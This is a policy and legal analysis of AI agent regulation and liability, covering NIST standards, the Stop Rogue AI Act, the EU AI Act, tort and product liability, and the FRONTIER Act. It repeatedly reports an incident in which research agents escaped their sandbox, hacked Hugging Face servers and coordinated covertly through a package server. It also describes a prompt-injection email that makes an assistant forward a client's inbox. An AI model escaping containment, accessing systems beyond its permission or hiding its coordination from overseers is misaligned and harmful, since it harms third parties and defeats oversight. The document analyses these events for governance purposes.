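NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims for agents that people can adopt with confidence, that operate securely on a user's behalf and that work together smoothly. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's three parts: industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

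Its early work was consultation, with comments on agent security due on 9 March and comments on a concept paper about agent identity due on 2 April. The security request concentrated on risks from an agent's model, while identity is handled by the software around the model.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would require NIST to publish standards, guidelines and best practices within a year of the bill becoming law, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). These would cover tamper-proof logs and ways to evaluate an agent's security and reliability. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2026 in response to the Hugging Face break-in and similar attacks.

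The summary in the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) adds four abilities that organisations should have:

- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems
- verify who built and operates each agent, without relying on the vendor's word
- monitor agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and actions outside their approved limits
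- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The bill therefore relies on procurement to get the standards adopted. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, and Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress. A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would create independent bodies to vet agent vendors.

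An inventory of agents would have added little at OpenAI in July, since the company had launched the agents itself. It would be more useful to a business whose staff switch on agents inside other software without telling anyone. Monitoring for actions outside approved limits could have helped OpenAI, but only if a person or program had stopped the run in response. Nearly all the bill's controls belong to the software layer. NIST would still have to do the hardest part, which is working out how to evaluate an agent's reliability.

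### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or deploy agents, and it covers four areas:

1. Assess the risks first, choose suitable uses, and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
2. Keep people accountable, with checkpoints where a person must approve significant actions.
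3. Use technical controls throughout the agent's life, including testing before release and access only to approved services.
4. Give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

The first area includes deciding whether to use an agent for the job at all, which a list of controls can easily leave out. The accountants could let an agent summarise clients' mail but not answer strangers. That would prevent the second version of the leak without any improvement to the model.

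The framework creates no penalties of its own. It could still matter in a dispute, because a company that ignored its regulator's published advice would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

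1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This is one of the few commitments that cover the model's behaviour as well as the software, since a company can't meet it just by writing a policy if its agents still break out. But the accord doesn't specify how a company should prevent break-outs or test whether it has succeeded.

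That omission weakens the third layer, because without a shared standard an auditor can only check a company's controls against the company's own description of them. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, so a shared standard may come later.

The accord adds no legal requirements, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. It also quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts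 the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

Existing law could give the accord a little force. US regulators can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and a victim's lawyer could cite the commitment on hacking as evidence of what the company knew it should prevent. The vague wording would make either case difficult. The accord also leaves out most companies that build agents on someone else's model, although these companies control many of the agents' permissions.

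### When an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no category for agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that legislators left one out deliberately, because they wanted rules that wouldn't need rewriting whenever the technology changed. An agent easily meets the act's definition of an AI system, but most of the demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems.

An agent can qualify in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, such as a medical device that needs outside assessment before sale. Or its maker can intend it for one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education and the administration of justice. An agent in a listed area can fall outside the category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task that poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

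The same technology can therefore be high-risk in one use and not in another. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that matches invoices to purchase orders usually isn't, but becomes so if it assesses people's creditworthiness. The accountants' assistant is not high-risk when it summarises mail. If the firm started using it to rank job applicants, the assistant would become high-risk, and the firm would take on a provider's legal duties because it had changed the system's intended purpose.

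| Company | In the accountants' case | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The AI developer | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. For a model with systemic risk, also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
| System provider | The software company | If high-risk: manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and complete a conformity assessment |
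| Deployer | The accountancy firm | If high-risk: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs, and suspend use if it presents a serious risk |

The model provider has the same duties whatever the accountants use the assistant for. The other two sets of duties mostly depend on that use, and the EU has postponed them. An ordinary mail assistant could forward a client's file to a thief and still not be covered by the act's rules on logging, oversight or cybersecurity for high-risk systems.

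### Gaps in the EU rules

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the act makes three assumptions that fit agents poorly: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. For example, an agent may gain new tools after release. The act requires providers to disclose information to each other, but each company may still know too little to see the danger.

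The paper also finds that the act barely covers malicious misuse of agents, which the code of practice for general-purpose models covers much more fully. Enforcement is another weakness. National authorities and the EU's AI Office divide the work, so an urgent problem could stall while they work out who is responsible. Governments also struggle to pay for the expertise they need.

Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the act itself. They think its requirements already address the main risks of agents in principle, but that companies lack detailed guidance. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Research classifying attacks on agents appeared too late for the draft cybersecurity standard to reflect it.

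Their strictest conclusion is that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the act's requirements if its provider can't trace *behavioural drift*, meaning changes in how the agent acts while it is in use, for example because it has stored new material in its memory. A provider that can't say how the system has changed can't show that its original assessment still applies. The act does let providers specify some changes in advance, much like the FDA's change control plans and with the same limits.

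The two papers disagree about how much law needs rewriting. Better standards could supply the missing guidance on permissions, logging and drift without new legislation. They couldn't bring the ordinary mail assistant under the high-risk rules, because its classification depends on the area of use. That would require a rule based on what an agent can do, such as send money or disclose confidential files.

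Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than with its internal design. The accountants' software company would then have to list "send mail to any address" as an action, which might prompt someone to ask why a summarising tool needs it.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, who studies operations management at Oxford, propose focusing oversight on the orchestration layer, the software that connects an agent's models and tools and passes results between them. It is a sensible place to put approvals, logs and limits because it can record the whole chain of actions, while each tool can record only its own part.

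Oversight of the orchestration layer would need to be combined with checks on outgoing connections and tests of the model. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a package server that was never meant for messages, so inspecting the official collaboration tool would have missed this coordination. Models are also taking over more of the planning, which leaves less orchestration software to inspect.

### Objections to standards

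Standards take years to write, which is slow for agents that change in months. A critic quoted by PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, complains that NIST has responded to agents with "more RFIs, more listening sessions, more convening". The EU's experience supports this complaint, since unfinished standards were a main reason it postponed its high-risk rules. Even if Congress passed the Stop Rogue AI Act immediately, NIST would have until late 2027 to publish.

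The delay matters less for controls that stay valid as models change. Least privilege dates from 1975 and still applies to new models, while lists of attacks go out of date quickly. A standards body could publish stable software requirements now and put the attack tests in a separate document that it updates every few months. If it waited until it could specify good model behaviour, it would delay controls that already work.

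The charge that standards favour large companies is harder to dismiss. Big firms can afford to send staff to committees, and the cost of compliance is a larger burden for small competitors. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that industry's role in writing EU standards could weaken the limits placed on agents. Suppliers also have a commercial interest in which standards are chosen. Infoblox, which sells software for managing internet domain names, supports the Stop Rogue AI Act and praises discovery standards built on the domain name system. The idea may still be good, but NIST should compare it with alternatives from people who don't sell such software.

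Open protocols and free testing tools would reduce the advantage, as would placing most of the work on the company that builds the agent. If the mail assistant comes with sending turned off and logging turned on, a five-person accountancy firm can meet most of a standard without hiring a consultant.

A company can also satisfy a standard with paperwork alone. It may write an access policy, show it to an auditor and leave the agent's send permission on. There is some evidence that basic controls have practical benefits. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims. Careful companies are more likely to join the scheme, so the controls probably explain only part of that difference.

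The better safeguard is to test the result. An auditor could send the accountants' assistant an email with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, then check whether anything arrived there. If it did, the company would fail the audit even if its access policy looked good.

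## Who is liable when an agent causes harm?

A company that fails an audit can repair its product, but someone whose data has already leaked will want compensation. After the third version of the accountancy leak, the firm's clients could try to sue the model's developer, the software company behind the assistant and its mail connector, the firm itself, or even the accountant who asked for the summary. They could also sue the stranger who hid the instruction, if anyone could find that person, but the Hugging Face break-in involved no such stranger.

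Nobody can sue the agent, which isn't a legal person and owns nothing. Companies can't easily blame it either. When an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

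| Legal route | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Does the layer matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime law | Someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Very little, because the case depends on what people knew and intended |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, causing a loss the law compensates | Yes, because a missing software control is easier to prove than inadequate training |
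| Product liability | A defective product caused injury or certain kinds of property damage | Not in principle, but a defect in a model is harder to demonstrate |
| Consumer protection | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | Hardly at all |
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise, causing a loss | Only if the contract divides responsibility that way |

### Computer crime without a criminal

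The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Its central offences require a person to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, adds that federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, and the company's investigators didn't connect its agents to the intrusion until a week after it ended.

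Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". US law can hold a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company forbade it. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it had permission to attack only the test server, which would be damning evidence if an employee had written it.

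But a company becomes guilty in this way by taking on a person's guilty mind, and the law doesn't recognise an AI agent as a person. Ohm's comparison is therefore a better argument for changing the law than for bringing a prosecution now. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that a business shouldn't get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one, and that courts should judge the conduct by objective standards instead of looking for intention.

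Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that the current act was the wrong place to look for a charge. He also doubts that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. A special rule for AI agents would depart from that principle, while a general rule against unintended access could apply to anyone who writes a program that connects to the wrong server.

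Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that AI companies can no longer plead ignorance when their agents break out. The first company this happened to could say it didn't know its agents were capable of it, but Kajunju thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, the next company would be acting knowingly.

Kajunju's argument probably reads "knowing" too broadly. A company may know that its agents sometimes break out without knowing that one of them is entering a particular server. Criminal law usually calls that recklessness, which isn't enough for an offence that requires intentional access. A prosecutor would have a better case against a company that strongly suspected another break-out and deliberately avoided finding out, since US courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The argument is much stronger in a negligence case, where the claimant has to show that the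 company should have foreseen the harm, not that it knew about the access.

Victims can bring civil claims under the CFAA if their losses reach $5,000 in a year, but they have to prove the same intention. The act also expressly rules out civil claims for negligent software design, so victims can't use it to sue over a sandbox that failed to contain an agent.

The act works normally when a person intended the access. It could apply to the stranger who planted the instruction in the accountants' mail, or to a user who gives an agent a stolen password. In November 2025 Amazon used it to sue Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. Perplexity had built the agent to do this, so the dispute was about whether the access was authorised.

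### Negligence and the price of a repair

A defendant can be negligent without intending harm. The US judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, a defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

Suppose 20,000 firms use the accountants' email assistant, and attackers target 400 of them in a year with hidden instructions to forward mail. Each successful attack costs the victims $500,000. The software company could spend $50,000 on code that switches off sending while the assistant is summarising, which would stop all of these leaks. The model's developer could instead spend $4 million on retraining that cuts each email's chance of success from one in 100 to one in 1,000. If every try is independent, the savings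 depend on how often the attackers try:

| Emails sent to each target | Leaks with neither repair | Leaks after retraining | Loss prevented by retraining | Loss prevented by the software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | $1.8 million | $2 million |
| 500 | 397 | 157 | $120 million | $199 million |
| 5,000 | 400 | 397 | $1.3 million | $200 million |

The software repair is worth its $50,000 in every row, so leaving it out looks careless. Retraining is worth $4 million only in the middle row. If the attackers send one email each, there are too few leaks to justify the cost, and if they send 5,000 each, nearly all the attackers succeed even after retraining. A judge would have to estimate how persistent the attackers are before deciding whether a developer who didn't retrain was careless.

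Real cases would be even harder. Retraining might protect thousands of other products, which would make it more worthwhile, but it might also make the model refuse legitimate work, a loss to customers that would not appear on any invoice. The claimant would have to show that retraining would have worked, but only the developer can retrain the model. And once the software company has made its repair, retraining prevents none of these particular leaks, so the developer can argue that someone else could have taken a much cheaper precaution.

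Claimants will therefore tend to avoid arguing about training if they can find a simpler omission. In OpenAI's case, they could point to the shared credential or to the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Pausing the test would have meant losing some computing time and delaying some research. A court could decide whether OpenAI should have accepted those losses without understanding why the model cheated.

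Negligence law can handle compound failures. If either a narrower permission or a better model would have prevented a leak, both omissions caused it, and a court can hold both companies liable. Courts can also hold a defendant liable when each of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a Minnesota court let a landowner recover from a railway whose fire had merged with another, even though the other fire might have destroyed the property by itself. Under the same rule, a company whose connector leaked messages could not escape liability by arguing that its model leaked them too.

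For a claimant, the kind of loss can be a bigger obstacle than proving the cause. US courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties had no contract or special relationship. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused such claims from local businesses that had lost income after a large gas leak. Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its property by taking control of its servers. A business that only lost sales while the site was being repaired would have a much weaker claim.

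### Product liability and the new EU directive

Under US product liability law, a claimant can win without proving that the maker was careless, but must show a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, so lawyers plead several theories at once. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit, alleges defective design and inadequate warnings under both strict product liability and negligence.

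California's design-defect rules could greatly affect liability for models. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer, which has the test results, would then have the difficult task of weighing the benefits of retraining the model against the drawbacks.

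The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, whether customers install it or use it online, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Free open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a claimant could sue both the software company and the developer of the model inside its assistant.

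A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how people will foreseeably use the product, how it interacts with other products, whether it keeps learning after release and whether it meets the relevant cybersecurity rules. This test does not require the claimant to identify which layer failed.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For an agent, that could mean its logs and reasoning traces. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

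- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a further presumption means the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

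Responsibility also continues after release. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company could therefore be liable if it changes a hosted model and makes a previously safe product defective.

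Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries can restrict it. It is unlikely to help developers in cases of prompt injection, because they have known about the weakness for years. The defence does not cover known defects just because they cannot be fixed.

The directive's main weakness is the harm it leaves out. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. An agent's maker could be liable if the agent deleted someone's family photographs. Hugging Face could recover nothing, because it is a company. The accountants' clients would probably recover nothing either, because the leak copied their emails without destroying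 them. Most of the July agents would fall outside the directive anyway, because OpenAI's research model was never on the market.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap by making it easier to get evidence and prove causation in claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by somebody else's agent still depend on each country's ordinary law of fault.

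### What contracts can and can't do

Contract law accommodates automation more easily than criminal law does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If the accountants' assistant accepts a supplier's offer without human review, the firm may have to pay.

Contracts also let companies in the supply chain settle in advance who pays for a failure. The software company could promise that its connector keeps customers' data separate, and the developer could promise to report changes to the model. But the larger company usually writes the terms and often caps its liability at the fees the customer paid, so a small deployer could owe its clients far more than it can recover from the developer.

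Most third parties harmed by an agent have no contract to rely on. Hugging Face may be an exception, because OpenAI was one of its customers. If the terms of OpenAI's account prohibited unauthorised access, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI broke them through its agents. A claim for breach of contract usually doesn't require proof of intent.

### The investigations and lawsuits against OpenAI

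State attorneys general have applied most of the public legal pressure on OpenAI over the break-in, mainly through consumer protection law. Fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, asking it to preserve its records and warning that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena on 20 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and served a subpoena on 30 September.

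Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly allege that it made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children, but they also cite its admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

California's suit of 16 November, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, is mainly about agents. In the complaint, Attorney General Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. The state thus blames the model, the software and the people in charge, and none of its legal claims requires a court to distinguish between them.

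One of the two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to prove intent. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes but didn't follow its own policies. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its research runs gives the allegation some support. The outcome will depend on exactly what OpenAI had promised about those runs.

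The other claim is public nuisance, which means interference with a right the community shares. This looks harder to win, because Hugging Face is a private company. Bonta tries to show a broader harm by arguing that a future loss of control could threaten almost anything connected to the internet. Courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance applies. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids.

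California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on how violations are counted. It would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, and $5 billion if each of a million misled customers did. The orders probably matter more than the penalties. Hugging Face may get nothing from the case, because OpenAI didn't receive the money that Hugging Face spent on its clean-up.

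The two sides also disagree about how candid OpenAI has been. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

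OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. In the statement, quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), OpenAI pointed to its technical report, the separate independent report and its stronger safeguards. Pusateri also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

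That last point may not help much in court. Other companies' failures don't make a misleading statement true, and it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every major lab has identified it. The point is stronger as an argument about fairness, because a judgment against one company would leave its competitors free to run similar tests until somebody sued them too.

California doesn't appear to have pleaded negligence or product liability. Florida pleaded both in June, in a suit over ChatGPT that also alleges misrepresentation and nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Because California's approach is narrower, it doesn't have to prove which precaution would have stopped the agents.

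### Strict liability, fault or compulsory insurance

Legal scholars disagree about whether a careful company should pay when its agent causes harm. It would have to pay under strict liability, as companies that use explosives generally do in the US, but not under fault liability.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that fault liability gives a company that takes reasonable care no reason to do less of a risky activity, because it pays nothing for the harm that remains. A developer with a reasonable sandbox could run ten times as many agents without expecting to pay any more. Strict liability would make it consider whether each additional run was worth the risk.

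Gabriel Weil applies similar reasoning in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Negligence cases usually concern a specific missing precaution, but the most important decision may be whether to train or release a model at all. Weil would impose strict liability on some advanced AI development by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity. The victim also wouldn't have to identify a repair to the model, so the court wouldn't need to estimate its cost.

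The objection to strict liability is that it can make the wrong company pay. The developer of the accountants' model had no control over the send permission. If it had to pay for every such leak, it might stop selling to small firms or raise prices even for careful ones. Fault liability gives the accounting firm a reason to check its own settings.

Strict liability is easiest to justify when a developer's own tests harm an outsider, as happened in July. The developer chose the model, the software and the number of agents, while the victim gained nothing from the test. A court could still reduce the award if the victim had been careless with its own security. Fault-based liability, combined with the EU's rules on evidence, would be a better starting point for ordinary deployments, where several companies share control.

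Neither rule works on a company that can't pay for the harm it causes. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. Suppose a start-up with $20 million could spend $1 million to remove a 1% annual chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The precaution would prevent an expected $10 million of damage a year, but it would save the start-up an expected $200,000 a year at most, because the start-up can't lose more than it has. The start-up therefore won't buy it.

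Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer that would have to pay the victims can charge more for an agent with broad permissions, or refuse to cover it. But insurers need many independent risks, and agents built on the same model can all fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $500,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $5 million, and will very rarely face more than 20. If the losses all come from one weakness in a shared model, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in claims in the other. The average annual loss is $5 million in both cases, but a small insurer would not survive a year with $500 million in claims.

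Some insurers are already limiting their coverage of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. California law also bars insurers from covering an insured's wilful acts, so victims could lose access to the insurance money if courts came to treat repeated break-outs as deliberate, as Kajunju's argument might encourage.

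Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a liability regime for AI modelled on the one for US nuclear power. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute up to a limit. Trout would make frontier developers strictly liable for the most serious AI accidents, with compulsory insurance and a cap on what they owe. Sharing costs would give developers a reason to monitor one another's safety. Losses above the cap would fall on others, probably the victims or taxpayers.

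Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of uninsurable losses before those losses happen. If an incident caused $1 million of harm but also carried a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, a court could add $100 million in punitive damages for that risk. This would give a rich developer a strong reason to prevent near misses. But courts would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, which would be much harder than estimating how many emails an attacker sends, and they might struggle even with that.

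Compulsory insurance also requires a way to identify who must buy it. Motor insurance works because cars have number plates, but agents have no equivalent. A bank, however, could ask for proof of insurance before letting an agent move money.

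## Should powerful agents need a licence, an audit or an emergency stop?

Damages and insurance mostly deal with harm an agent has already done. Several members of Congress want a regulator that could stop a dangerous model earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier models, none of which Congress had passed by 4 December 2026. The strictest would require government approval before a company could release a model. That requirement would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in arose from internal testing.

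### Five different powers

People use "licensing" loosely for at least five powers, and a government can adopt any of them without the others.

| Power | What it does | What the regulator must be able to measure | Layer it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Shows who trains powerful models and whom to call | Computing power, spending and ownership | Neither |
| Audit by a licensed third party | Sends independent experts to examine a company's safeguards | Whether the safeguards exist, work and are strong enough | Mostly software; the model through tests |
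| Approval before release | Keeps a model off the market until it passes | How the model will behave in uses that haven't begun | Mostly the model |
| Licence that can be withdrawn | Stops a company that breaks continuing conditions | Whether the company still meets each condition | Either, depending on the conditions |
| Emergency suspension | Halts a model at once | Whether serious harm is close | Both |

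Approval applies to a product, while a licence applies to the person or company that makes or uses it. In the US, for example, the FDA approves new drugs, while state medical boards license the doctors who prescribe them and can take those licences away. An AI company could need a licence to develop frontier models, approval for each model, or both.

Suspension works for both model failures and software failures because it doesn't depend on knowing which one occurred. Once a model is off, it can't leak mail, whether the fault lay in its training or in its permissions. But suspending the accountants' model would also cut off all the other businesses that rely on it, most of which would have done nothing wrong.

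### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers. As introduced, the bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

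| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report when deploying a new model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly compliance audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
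| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

These thresholds leave gaps. A company must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to leave the bottom tier, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion but sold nothing would need no framework or audit. The scheme's regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the bill wouldn't cover it. The software company behind the accountants' assistant would have no duties, because it trains no frontier model.

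Registration resembles a licence in one respect: a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing. But the filing covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse it on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, about 1% of what even the lowest-spending company in the tier spends on AI each year.

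An auditor checks each year whether a developer followed its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A developer with a weak framework could still pass, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Very large developers therefore also need an *independent verification organisation* to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. That organisation needs a federal licence, but the developer doesn't.

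Verifiers would report at least every six months and examine internal use as well as released models. They would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the state laws. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. A verifier would have very little evidence about which probability is right.

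A verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. This immunity may persuade firms to enter a market in which one mistake could bankrupt them, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main threat to a careless verifier. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, had concerns about the sponsors' earlier draft but praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

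Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. The sponsors' June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill uses the same four categories as the state laws but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them: unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but OpenAI would have struggled to argue that its agents' takeover of the package server didn't qualify. Failing to report could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

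### The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*. The procedure has two stages:

1. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. It can request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days.
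2. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a fresh finding each time.

A developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. No court can review a provisional order before the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for more than a month before a judge considered the evidence. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

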